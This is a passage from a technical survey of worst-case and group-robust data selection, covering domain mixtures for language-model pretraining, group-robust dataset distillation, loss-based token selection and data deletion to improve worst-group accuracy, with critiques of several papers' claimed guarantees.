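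The robust mixture was far from equal, with general web text rising from 11% to 61% and scientific papers from arXiv falling from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still improved on every domain, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between also helps with the rest. If so, a worst-case mixture can also improve the average, which the quotas in most of the DRoP experiments did not. But the default mixture had been set by rules of thumb, so part of the gain could come from correcting a poor starting point.

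### How stable the weights are

The best weights for a small model may not be the best for a large one. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the 8-billion-parameter model's worst loss rose from 1.46 to 1.58. The larger proxy also gave most of the additional weight to a different collection of web pages. The researchers think the worst-case training procedure works less well for larger proxies.

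Later work found other sources of instability. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the weights from DoReMi and a related method, DoGE, were sensitive to how long the proxy trained or slow to settle. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points to noise as a cause. Language models usually see each text only once, so the loss measured on a domain depends on which texts happen to come up, and the weights can swing widely. Averaging the weights over training, as DoReMi does, smooths the final mixture but doesn't make the loss measurements more reliable.

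*Aioli* (2024) used models with 160 million parameters to compare existing methods for mixing data sources with stratified sampling, which takes equal amounts from every source. Each existing method did worse than stratified sampling on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token). Equal shares are therefore a useful baseline for mixtures, as a random subset is for pruning.

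### Mixtures for several target tasks

If people know the tasks a model will face but not how often each will come up, they can take the worst case over tasks instead of over the domains of the training text. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, measure the relative improvement on each task $n$ at training step $t$:

$$r_n=\frac{l_n(\theta_t)-l_n(\theta_{t+1})}{l_n(\theta_t)},$$

where $l_n$ is the loss on that task. The method gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly, then shifts the mixture towards the domains whose gradients would help those tasks most. For example, if one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.8 and another's from 2.0 to 1.94, the improvements are 5% and 3%, and the second task gets more weight. Dividing by the current loss prevents tasks with large losses from appearing to progress fastest.

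Fan and colleagues trained models with 700 million parameters on text in 20 topic clusters, with six reasoning benchmarks as targets. Average accuracy was 49.6% with GRAPE, 48.7% with DoGE, which weighted all the tasks equally, and 48.1% with equal domain shares. GRAPE did better than equal shares on all six tasks, although by half a point or less on two, while DoGE did better on only three. In a second experiment, they mixed six widely used languages to help a model learn eight others. GRAPE had the lowest loss on every target language. RegMix, which set the mixture before training, helped most of the targets but did worse on Dutch and Danish.

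GRAPE uses validation data from each task throughout training, so these results don't show how well the mixture would serve a task nobody had listed. Slow improvement is also an ambiguous signal, because the model may have had too little training on the task or no available text may help. Fan and colleagues found that the training of the 700-million-parameter model focused on a single difficult task late in the run, while the training of a smaller one was spread over several. They didn't tune the method's settings extensively, and their proof that it converges requires a convexity assumption that language models don't satisfy.

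*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proposes another way to choose the mixture. It combines several expert models, finds the mixture of domains that is hardest for the combination, and suggests training a single model on that mixture. However, that mixture may not be the hardest for the new model, and the mathematics uses an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself.

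Worst-case mixtures haven't replaced average-case ones. *Olmix*, for example, looks for the mixture with the lowest average loss over a set of tasks, so a large gain on one task can offset a loss on another.

### How much of a domain, and which examples

A mixture weight sets how much text comes from each domain but not which texts. DoReMi samples uniformly at random within each domain, as DRoP does within each class. If a domain of 10 billion tokens has a 5% share of a 100-billion-token run, training uses a random half of it. With a 20% share, training would have to use the whole domain twice. DRoP never repeats examples, so a class's quota can't exceed the number of examples in the class.

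Choosing individual texts also determines the domain mixture, even if no one sets it directly. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) selects examples at each training step and calculates each domain's resulting weight as its share of the selected examples. Two selections can therefore have the same domain weights but contain completely different texts.

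Smaller domains allow finer control over which texts the model sees. Fan and colleagues found clearer benefits with the 20 topic clusters than with seven domains defined only by source. But as domains get smaller, a few texts increasingly determine which one is worst. Xie and colleagues warn that a worst-case method could then put all its weight on a small set of examples.

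## Selecting by the highest losses

If nobody has labelled the groups needed for quotas, the model's losses can still show where it is weak. A low tail loss over a given fraction of examples limits the average loss of every group at least that large. Researchers have used this idea to make small sets of synthetic images and to pick the words a language model learns from.

### Distilling images cluster by cluster

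Many methods of dataset distillation use gradient matching, for which Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, give the objective

$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\nabla\ell_S(\theta_t),\nabla\ell_T(\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ are the losses on the synthetic and real data, $\theta_t$ the network's parameters at step $t$, and $D$ a distance between gradients. Distribution matching compares the features that a network extracts from the two sets instead. In both cases the target is the training data as a whole, so a rare group has little influence on it.

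Vahidian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization*, add worst-case training to these methods. They repeat four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images.
2. Assign each real image to the nearest synthetic image of its class, so that every synthetic image has a cluster of real ones around it.
3. Train the network to reduce the tail losses of the clusters.
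4. Adjust the synthetic images by gradient or distribution matching, using that network.

With $k$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_k$, the objective in the third step is

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\frac1k\sum_i\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_i)+\max_i\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_i)\Big].$$

The objective also includes the ordinary training loss, for stability. With ten clusters, the worst one has a weight of 1.1 and each of the others has 0.1, so the worst gets 55% of the total weight. A cluster's size doesn't affect its weight, which helps clusters with few images.

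The robust objective influences the synthetic images only indirectly, by changing the network used for matching. The images are still matched to the real data as a whole, but the robust objective seems to spread them out. In a plot of one ImageNet class, the images from the robust version cover the real images more evenly than those from the ordinary method, which form small clumps.

### Results with ten images per class

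Vahidian and colleagues added their objective to two gradient-matching methods: IDC, which adjusts pixels, and GLaD, which adjusts the inputs of an image generator. With ten images per class, 100 synthetic images replace the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Worst-cluster accuracy is the lowest accuracy among ten clusters of test images formed by pixel colour. The tests also included images with added noise, blur or inverted colours. Each cell below gives accuracy without and with the robust objective.

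| Test images | CIFAR-10, IDC | CIFAR-10, GLaD | ImageNet-10, IDC | ImageNet-10, GLaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% → 68.6% | 46.7% → 50.2% | 72.8% → 74.6% | 50.9% → 55.2% |
| Worst cluster | 63.3% → 65.0% | 40.2% → 46.7% | 61.4% → 65.7% | 34.9% → 47.1% |
| Noise | 57.2% → 59.4% | 44.1% → 49.5% | 65.8% → 68.8% | 48.6% → 53.9% |
| Blur | 48.3% → 50.5% | 36.9% → 39.0% | 71.9% → 74.1% | 47.9% → 54.6% |
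| Inverted colours | 25.6% → 26.5% | 10.6% → 13.0% | 27.8% → 30.3% | 17.0% → 21.6% |

The robust version is more accurate in all twenty comparisons, and it improves standard accuracy too. The largest gain is 12.2 points, on the worst cluster of ImageNet-10 with GLaD. That figure may be imprecise, because if the test set has ImageNet's usual 50 images per class, a cluster contains about 50 images on average, and 12 points correspond to about six of them. With IDC on CIFAR-10, the worst cluster gains only 1.7 points, little more than the 1.1-point gain in standard accuracy.

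Higher accuracy under shift doesn't always mean a smaller drop from standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the drop under colour inversion grew slightly with the robust version of both methods, from 41.9 to 42.1 points for IDC and from 36.1 to 37.2 for GLaD. With GLaD, the drop under blur also grew, from 9.8 to 11.2 points. In these cases, the robust version does better on shifted images only because it does better in general. Inverted colours remain hard for every version. On inverted ImageNet-10, robust GLaD scored about the same as ten random real images per class, which gave 21.0%. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

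The gains are smaller with distribution-matching methods such as IDM. On CIFAR-10, adding the robust objective to IDM raised standard accuracy from 67.5% to 68.1% and worst-cluster accuracy from 62.1% to 63.2%.

MetaShift, the cat and dog dataset, is a better test of the original problem because its groups reflect a spurious correlation rather than pixel colours. Vahidian and colleagues distilled it with GLaD to 50 images per class. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.2% and worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0%, without group labels. On ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% to 38.6%. Despite these gains, a cat and dog model with 57.0% accuracy on its worst group is far from usable, because guessing would score 50%.

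Giving rare clusters more weight may not be enough to close such gaps. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) reports that gaps between demographic groups persist in distilled data even after the group sizes are corrected. It attributes the gaps to differences between groups in how the inputs predict the label, which are hard to represent together in a very small synthetic set.

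### Where the improvement comes from

Vahidian and colleagues also tested the two parts of the objective separately, using GLaD on CIFAR-10. Worst-cluster accuracy was 40.2% with neither, 44.2% with only the maximum, 45.3% with only the average, and 46.7% with both. The order was the same on another ten-class subset of ImageNet. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require the maximum, the term that singles out the worst cluster.

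The tail loss seems to matter less than the clustering. Accuracy was highest at $\alpha=0.8$, but it was only slightly lower at $\alpha=1$, where the tail loss becomes a plain average.

It's also unclear which tail the experiments used. The formula in the preprint averages the lowest losses in each cluster and negates the result, a convention for financial returns, where low values are the bad ones. Minimising that formula for losses would make the model worse, so the experiments can't have used it exactly as printed. But Vahidian and colleagues attribute the slightly lower accuracy at $\alpha=1$ to including examples with large losses, and an average of the highest losses would include them at every $\alpha$.

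For the earlier list of ten losses (eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 3.0), the mean of the highest 80% is 0.575 and the mean of the lowest 80% is 0.1. If the experiments used the lowest 80%, the method left out the hardest fifth of each cluster and relied on the clusters alone for protection.

Batch size is another possible cause of the improvement. Vahidian and colleagues increased it to 256 because estimating tail losses requires many examples. With batches of 64, the robust version of GLaD scored 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on the worst cluster, almost the same as ordinary GLaD's scores. If ordinary GLaD also used smaller batches, some of the improvement may come from the larger batches.

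More clusters don't necessarily give more protection. With 50 synthetic images per class, worst-cluster accuracy was 56.6% with ten clusters and 53.2% with 30. Standard accuracy with 30 clusters was 59.9%, no better than ordinary GLaD. Splitting a batch of 256 into 30 clusters leaves fewer than nine images in each on average, so the estimate of the worst loss is noisy. The extra computation is moderate, about 30 seconds on top of a 70-second training loop with IDC.

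### The claimed guarantee for every subgroup

Vahidian and colleagues argue that their method guarantees good performance in every subgroup $Q$ of the population. If $\theta^*$ is the model trained on the synthetic set $S$, they conclude that

$$F(\theta^*,Q)\le F(\theta^*,S)\quad\text{for all }Q,$$

where $F$ is the loss. In words, no subgroup has a higher loss than the synthetic data.

This inequality can't hold in general. A network can usually fit 100 synthetic images almost perfectly, so the right-hand side is close to zero. The loss in every subgroup would then also have to be close to zero, yet the best worst-cluster accuracy for GLaD on ImageNet-10 was 47.1%.

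The courier example shows why the argument fails. A single two-day delivery can match the gradient of all 100 past deliveries at every $\theta$. If that delivery is the synthetic set, the gradients match for any model the robust training produces. A model trained on it predicts two days and has zero loss on the synthetic set, but its loss on island deliveries, which take 11 days, is $\tfrac12(2-11)^2=40.5$.

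The proof relies on a large-sample result, which states that the probability that a subgroup's true loss exceeds the loss calculated on the synthetic set together with $N$ training examples shrinks roughly as fast as $e^{-rN}$ for some positive $r$. Such a rate doesn't make the loss on a small synthetic set an upper bound on every subgroup's loss.

The proof has other gaps. It requires $\alpha$ to be below one half, whereas the experiments use 0.8. It also assumes that if some estimator has the required property, minimising tail loss must produce one, which doesn't follow. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, which cover only the clusters, distortions and groups that Vahidian and colleagues chose.

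### Picking tokens for a language model

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, select by loss during the pretraining of language models, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Many tokens are easy to predict and teach the model little. ESLM removes them from each batch in two stages:

1. The first layer or first few layers of the model score each sequence of text by the average loss or uncertainty of its tokens. ESLM drops the lowest-scoring sequences.
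2. The full model scores every token in the remaining sequences. ESLM drops the lowest-scoring tokens and updates the model using the rest.

A typical setting drops a tenth of the tokens at each of the two stages, so about 81% remain. ESLM selects tokens anew for every batch and doesn't produce a smaller dataset to store. An adaptive version drops more tokens as the tail loss falls and fewer as it rises. In tests, it settled at dropping 10% to 20%.

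There are two ways to score a token. One uses its loss, $-\log P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The other uses entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),$$

which measures how uncertain the model is over all possible next tokens $v$. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, and one of the unlikely ones comes next. The loss is high, at 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.11. The loss version would probably keep this token and the entropy version would probably drop it.

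With loss as the score, the second stage minimises the average loss over the 90% of tokens in the batch with the highest loss. The corresponding worst case is mild, because no token can count for more than $1/0.9$, or 1.11, times its normal weight. Even if both stages gave extra weight to the same tokens, the limit would be $1/0.81$, or 1.23. A group with 5% of the tokens could then receive at most 6.2% of the total weight.

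Bal and colleagues describe the link to distributionally robust optimisation as an interpretation, not a formal guarantee. Scoring examples by entropy instead of loss removes even the link to tail loss.

### What ESLM saves

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a 6-billion-token mixture of seven domains. For the smallest model, ESLM needed 16% less computation than ordinary training to reach the same validation loss. For the 350-million-parameter model, the saving was up to 22.5%. Most of this saving came from dropping whole sequences, which saved 15% on its own, while token selection alone saved 2%.

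The paper's random baseline needed almost four times as much computation as ordinary training. If it also dropped only about a tenth of the tokens, such a large increase is surprising and doesn't fit the strong results of random subsets elsewhere.

Although ESLM needed less arithmetic, its two versions took 9.9 and 11.7 hours to reach the target, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. They were slower because current processors handle irregular selections of tokens inefficiently.

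Scores on later tasks differed little. Over nine benchmarks, the 124-million-parameter models averaged 39.4% with loss selection, 39.0% with entropy selection and 38.5% with ordinary training. At 774 million parameters and with equal domain shares, the averages were 43.6%, 43.8% and 43.8%, in the same order. These figures use each model's best score on each benchmark during training, which makes such small differences even harder to interpret.

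None of these results directly tests robustness to shift. Bal and colleagues used two domain mixtures, one with equal shares and one with shares from DoReMi, and ESLM saved computation on both. Testing for deployment shift would require training on one mixture and measuring the loss on another, or at least reporting the loss in the worst domain. The benchmarks differ from the training text, but an average over nine of them is weak evidence about performance on the least favourable one. Bal and colleagues leave guarantees for data outside the training distribution to future work.

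### High loss also marks bad data

A high loss can mean either that an example is rare or that its label is wrong. This is the main objection to selecting by loss, and it also applies to difficulty scores. As training continues, the loss on learnable examples falls, so the highest losses increasingly come from bad data.

If random tokens from ESLM's vocabulary of 50,304 replace some of the correct next tokens, any model's average loss on these corrupted tokens is at least $\ln 50{,}304$, or 10.8. Bal and colleagues used a target validation loss of 2.6, so selection by loss would keep almost all the corrupted tokens. If they make up 5% of the tokens and ESLM drops the easiest tenth, their share rises to about $5/90$, or 5.6%.

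Bal and colleagues ran this test, corrupting 5% and then 10% of the targets. ESLM still reached the target loss with less computation than ordinary training, 5.4% and 5.8% less respectively. They conclude that selection reduces the harm from corrupted targets. But the reduction in computation was much smaller than the 16% on clean data for the smallest model, which fits the objection better, although the experiments may differ in other ways. The test is also gentle, because a method that keeps 90% of the tokens can concentrate the noise only slightly.

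### Ways to separate rare from wrong

Limiting the weight on the tail reduces the damage from bad data, and ESLM does this by keeping most tokens. If the tail is the worst 10% of examples, any 5% of the examples can receive up to half the total weight. If the tail is the worst 80%, they can receive up to 6.3%, and if it is the worst 90%, up to 5.6%. The limit is the same whether the 5% are rare patients or wrong labels, so making noise harmless this way also removes most of the protection against shift.

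Ignoring the very highest losses, as Zhai and colleagues did in the earlier COMPAS experiments, makes it possible to emphasize the rest of the tail more strongly. This works if bad examples have higher losses than rare ones. Completely random targets in text probably have higher losses, but a plausible wrong diagnosis may have a lower loss than a correct diagnosis of a rare disease.

Selecting by entropy avoids part of the problem because entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label. A wrong label after an easy sentence has a high loss but low entropy, so entropy selection would tend to drop it. But entropy is also high where the text is naturally unpredictable, such as at the start of a list of names. Entropy selection can also miss a rare group on which the model is confidently wrong, and those errors are among the most important after a shift.

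Another remedy is to subtract a reference model's loss from the current model's loss. Rho-1 (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scores tokens this way, as DoReMi does for whole domains. A random wrong token with a loss of 11 under both models scores zero, so the method drops it. A technical term with a loss of 5 under the current model and 2 under the reference model scores 3, so the method keeps it.

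This works only if the reference model has learnt the rare material. If a dialect is so rare that the reference model has a loss of 4.9 on it and the current model has a loss of 5, the score is 0.1, and the method treats the dialect as noise. Using a reference model trained on clean but narrow data could therefore remove the groups that worst-case selection is supposed to protect.

Bal and colleagues compared ESLM with Rho-1 on clean data. For the smallest model, Rho-1 needed 12% more computation than ordinary training, including the computation used to run the reference model. But their reference was an ordinary model trained on the same mixture, while Rho-1 works best with a reference trained on high-quality data. Under label noise, they report ESLM's savings only relative to ordinary training, so those figures don't show whether subtracting a reference loss would have worked better.

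Averaging losses over clusters, as Vahidian and colleagues do, reduces the influence of isolated errors. Suppose one cluster has 24 images with a loss of 0.2 and one mislabelled image with a loss of 5, while every image in another cluster has a loss of 1. The average losses are 0.39 and 1, so selecting the highest average picks the second cluster, although the highest single loss is in the first. If only the highest losses in each cluster are averaged, that tail must be wide enough to dilute such errors. With the worst 10% of each cluster, the first would have an average tail loss of 2.12 and would wrongly count as the harder one.

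Clustering doesn't help when the bad examples resemble each other. All the images from a broken camera may form one cluster, whose loss stays high however long the network trains. If rare examples are scattered across many clusters, averaging hides them just as it hides wrong labels. The experiments by Vahidian and colleagues don't show how often this happens, because their noise test distorts the test images and leaves the training labels correct.

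## What robustness costs in size and average accuracy

When a subset's size is fixed, every extra example from a rare group replaces one from a common group. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this can lower average accuracy, and how many more examples the subset would need to avoid the loss.

### An illustrative model

Suppose the error rate in group $k$ is $a_k/m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of examples kept from the group and $a_k$ reflects how hard the group is to learn. The majority makes up 95% of the data and has $a=10$. The minority makes up 5% and has $a=20$, so it needs twice as many examples to reach the same error rate. The subset can hold 600 examples.

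Average-case selection minimises

$$0.95\cdot\frac{10}{m_1}+0.05\cdot\frac{20}{m_2},\qquad m_1+m_2=600.$$

Average error is lowest when one more example from either group would reduce it by the same amount. If $\pi_k$ is the share of group $k$, $m_k$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_ka_k}$. Worst-case selection makes the two groups' error rates equal, so $m_k$ is proportional to $a_k$. The table also includes a random subset and one with equal numbers of examples from each group.

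| Split | Majority and minority examples | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 570 and 30 | 1.8% | 66.7% | 5.0% |
| Best average | 453 and 147 | 2.2% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| Equal groups | 300 and 300 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Best worst case | 200 and 400 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Compared with the split with the lowest average error, the worst-case split lowers the minority's error by 8.6 points and raises the average error by 2.2. A split with equal groups gets 6.9 points of that 8.6-point reduction and raises the average error by only 0.7.

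For any shares and difficulties, the random subset and the worst-case split have the same average error, $\sum_k a_k$ divided by the size of the subset. A robust method can therefore match the random baseline on average and still be well below the best average accuracy possible at that size.

The splits also differ in how many examples they need to reach a given error. The best average split always gives the minority 24.5% of the subset, so it needs about 1,630 examples to include the 400 that bring the minority's error down to 5%. A random subset would need 8,000. The worst-case split needs 1,080 examples to match the 2.8% average error that the best average split achieves with 600.

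### Scarce groups and shared learning

A dataset may contain fewer than 400 minority examples. One with 2,000 examples has only 100, so the minority's error can't fall below 20%. Average-case selection keeps all 100 and 500 from the majority. Worst-case selection also keeps all 100, and its worst error is 20% with any number of majority examples from 50 upwards, so both criteria can choose the same subset. Worst-case selection then needs no extra examples and loses no average accuracy, but it also gives no extra protection. Lowering the worst error would require new minority data.

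As examples are added to a training subset, worst-group accuracy can stop improving long before average accuracy does. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 500 from the minority group, the lowest possible minority error is 4%. Training on all 500 minority examples and 250 majority examples achieves this, so the worst-group error is the same as with the full dataset. But the average error is also 4%, compared with 0.3% with the full dataset.

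The model also assumes that examples from one group do not reduce error on the other. Suppose instead that each example helps the other group a fifth as much as one of that group's own examples. The split with the best average accuracy then has 530 majority and 70 minority examples, with an average error of 2.3% and a minority error of 11.3%. The worst-case split has 150 majority and 450 minority examples, and the error is 4.2% on both groups. A random subset now also has an average error of 2.3%, so the worst-case split's average error is about 1.8 points higher than even the random baseline's. This version is probably closer to many image datasets, in which random subsets are hard to beat on average accuracy.

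How much training on one group helps the model on another depends on how similar the two groups are in the model's feature space. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* derives an upper bound on the fairness gap from training on synthetic data that depends on where the groups lie in that space as well as on their sizes. Protecting the smallest group can therefore require a larger subset, or reduce average accuracy more, in one dataset than in another with the same group sizes.

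### FairCore and its lower bound

Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, present a theorem about the harm that average-case selection does to small groups. The ICML website lists the work without stating whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. According to the theorem, any "global-objective coreset" of size $m$ leaves group $j$ with an excess risk of at least the order of

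$$\frac{\sigma_j^2\rho_j}{m},\qquad \rho_j=\frac{n}{n_j}.$$

Excess risk usually means the expected loss above the lowest achievable, and $\sigma_j^2$ presumably measures the noise in group $j$. The full dataset has $n$ examples, $n_j of them in group $j$. A random subset would contain about $m/\rho_j$ examples from the group, so the bound is the noise divided by that number.

In the illustrative model, with $a_j$ in place of $\sigma_j^2$, the formula gives the minority's error under the random subset, 66.7%, while the best average split lowers that error to 13.6%. An unstated constant in the bound could explain this gap, but not the difference in how the bound and the error grow as the minority's share shrinks. If that share fell to a quarter of its present value, the bound would quadruple, while the minority's error under the best average split would rise by a factor of only 1.8.

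The theorem therefore can't apply to every subset chosen for low average error. It would make sense if "global-objective" meant methods that keep the groups in roughly their original proportions. It could also be about the worst case allowed by an approximation guarantee on the total loss. Such a guarantee allows large errors in small groups, but a subset can satisfy it without having them.

FairCore itself aims to approximate the loss of every group to within $\delta$, using a subset whose size is at most of the order of

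$$\frac{kd}{\delta^2}\log\frac{kB}{\delta}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the chosen type can label in every possible way. $B$ is probably an upper limit on the loss. Halving the tolerance slightly more than quadruples the required size. The groups' shares don't appear in the formula, so a rare group needs about as many examples as a common one. For neural networks, $d$ generally grows at least as fast as the number of parameters, and the required size can easily exceed the size of the dataset.

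The two results don't prove that FairCore needs fewer examples than a global method. Suppose there are two groups, one with a 5% share, and the target is 0.05. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, the lower bound for a global method is $400\sigma^2$ examples, while the size formula gives $800d$ for FairCore. FairCore's number is larger whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 1.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Bukkapatnam and colleagues tested on three multilingual benchmarks, keeping 10% of the data. FairCore's worst-group accuracy was up to 14.2 points higher than random sampling's and up to 6.5 points higher than GradMatch's.

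The five runs showed no statistically significant loss of average accuracy, but they are too few to rule out a modest one. In a paired t-test on five runs, the mean difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the per-run differences. If that standard deviation were one point, an observed loss of 1.2 points would not be significant.

### Balancing groups by deletion

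In practice, deleting majority examples can help the minority even if no minority examples are added, whereas in the illustrative model it helps only by making room for more of them. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) kept every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. They compared training on this subset with ordinary training on all the data and with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the worst group's loss.

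In MultiNLI, one of the four datasets, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence are a spurious sign of contradiction. In the table below, the fractions of training data kept are calculated from the group sizes, and the other columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Fraction kept by balancing | Ordinary training | Equal groups by deletion | Group DRO |
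|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 3.4% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Training on 224 Waterbirds images gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on all 4,795. Each training pass took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for the other two methods.

Balancing discards too much of MultiNLI, over 95% of the data, to remove a mild spurious correlation. Only about 7% of the examples contain the negation words, so the correlation helps with few of them and a model has to learn much more than that. Group DRO does nine points better by using all the data.

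Balancing only the classes by deleting examples requires no group labels, but it can delete examples from groups that are already rare within a class. On CivilComments, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted examples came from such groups.

Deletion can also move a decision boundary when weighting can't. If a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest that boundary determine its position, so deleting them moves it, but giving them different positive weights doesn't. The deep networks behaved similarly. With weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group weighting but only 1.5 for deletion.

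### Why a larger majority can do harm

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, use the most extreme examples in each group to explain why deleting data helps. With a single feature, the widest-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. A larger sample's highest and lowest values are usually more extreme, so the threshold shifts towards the smaller class.

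Suppose the majority has 10,000 examples with an average of −3.5, the minority has 100 with an average of 3.5, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10,000 values lies on average 3.85 above the mean, and the lowest of 100 lies 2.51 below it. The expected threshold is therefore

$$\frac{(-3.5+3.85)+(3.5-2.51)}{2}=0.67.$$

At that threshold, the model misclassifies 0.23% of the minority. If random deletion reduces the majority to 100 examples, the expected threshold returns to zero, where the error is 0.02%.

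The effect disappears when values are uniformly distributed, because no value can exceed a fixed limit. The maximum of 100 examples is already close to that limit, so another 9,900 examples hardly raise the maximum. Deleting examples then has no systematic benefit and can make the threshold slightly less accurate.

A similar argument applies to groups within a class. As the majority groups grow, their extreme examples eventually determine the boundary, and the minority examples no longer affect it. The model then uses the spurious feature as if there were no counterexamples. Equal group sizes restore the symmetry, so the boundary depends on the feature that really indicates the class.

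Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the effect to "heavy tails", but their theorems cover distributions such as the normal, which extreme value theory classes as light-tailed. They don't analyse heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto. The theory also assumes a linear model that fits its training data perfectly. As evidence, they show that the main features of a Waterbirds network don't look uniformly distributed, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish what causes the effect.

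In one set of experiments, a ResNet-50 was trained on the full data, then only its last layer was retrained on groups of equal size. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. This doesn't show that a small subset would be enough to train the whole network, because the network had learnt its features from all the images.

### Deleting only the harmful examples

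Balancing treats all majority examples alike, although some do more harm than others. D3M, from Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, looks for the ones that harm the weakest groups. It needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training data, and works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation example.
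2. Average these effects within each validation group.
3. Combine the group averages, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Delete the training examples whose combined effect is negative, and retrain.

If $\tau_{g,i}$ is the average effect of training example $i$ on group $g$, and $\ell_g$ is that group's loss, the combined effect is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

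Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5, which gives them weights of 0.21 and 0.79. An example that helps the first by 0.03 and harms the second by 0.02 has a combined effect of about −0.009, so D3M deletes it. With equal weights the effect would be 0.005, and D3M would keep it.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy on four tasks. The CelebA age task is to tell young faces from old, with gender as the spurious feature. AUTO-D3M is a version of D3M that infers the groups from the estimated effects.

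| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Equal groups by deletion | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

D3M beats balancing on all four, most clearly on the age task and MultiNLI. The age dataset has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, so balancing has to remove 30,000. Jain and colleagues report that D3M needed to remove only 10,000. Elsewhere they say balancing removes 2.4 times as many examples as D3M, rather than 3 times, perhaps because deleting every example with a negative effect removes slightly more than the best number.

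The gains over ordinary training depend heavily on the baseline. Ordinary training reached 57.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds here and 63% in the experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, but 85.5% in those by Idrissi and colleagues. The networks differed, but Idrissi and colleagues also tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average across the four datasets. Good settings can therefore provide much of the protection without deleting any training data.

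Part of D3M's benefit may come from removing wrong labels. Jain and colleagues looked at faces from the subpopulations with the most harmful average effects, such as young people with grey hair, and found labelling errors in many of them. Their example is a confusion between platinum blond and grey hair, which doesn't show whether the age labels were also wrong. If some age labels were wrong, D3M could distinguish those examples from rare but correct ones, provided the correct ones help a validation group and the wrong ones harm it.

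AUTO-D3M doesn't entirely remove the need for validation groups. It divides each class in two using the main pattern in the estimated effects, and Jain and colleagues picked that pattern by inspection for MultiNLI. They also point out that the fully unlabelled problem has no general solution, because for any imperfect model, someone could define a group consisting only of its errors.

On ImageNet, Jain and colleagues corrected one class at a time. For red wolves, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.4%, while accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 63.97% to 63.71%. That drop is small, but if similar losses added up, correcting ten classes would lower overall accuracy by between two and three points.

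### Pruning against correlations without group labels

Newer work tries to break spurious correlations without group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) argues that ordinary difficulty scores mostly measure whether the spurious feature agrees with the label. On Waterbirds, removing an image's background changes its EL2N score considerably.

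Their analysis of a simplified network gives a condition for this. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and $\alpha$ the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Early in training, the expected loss separates agreeing examples from counterexamples, regardless of how hard the real feature is, if

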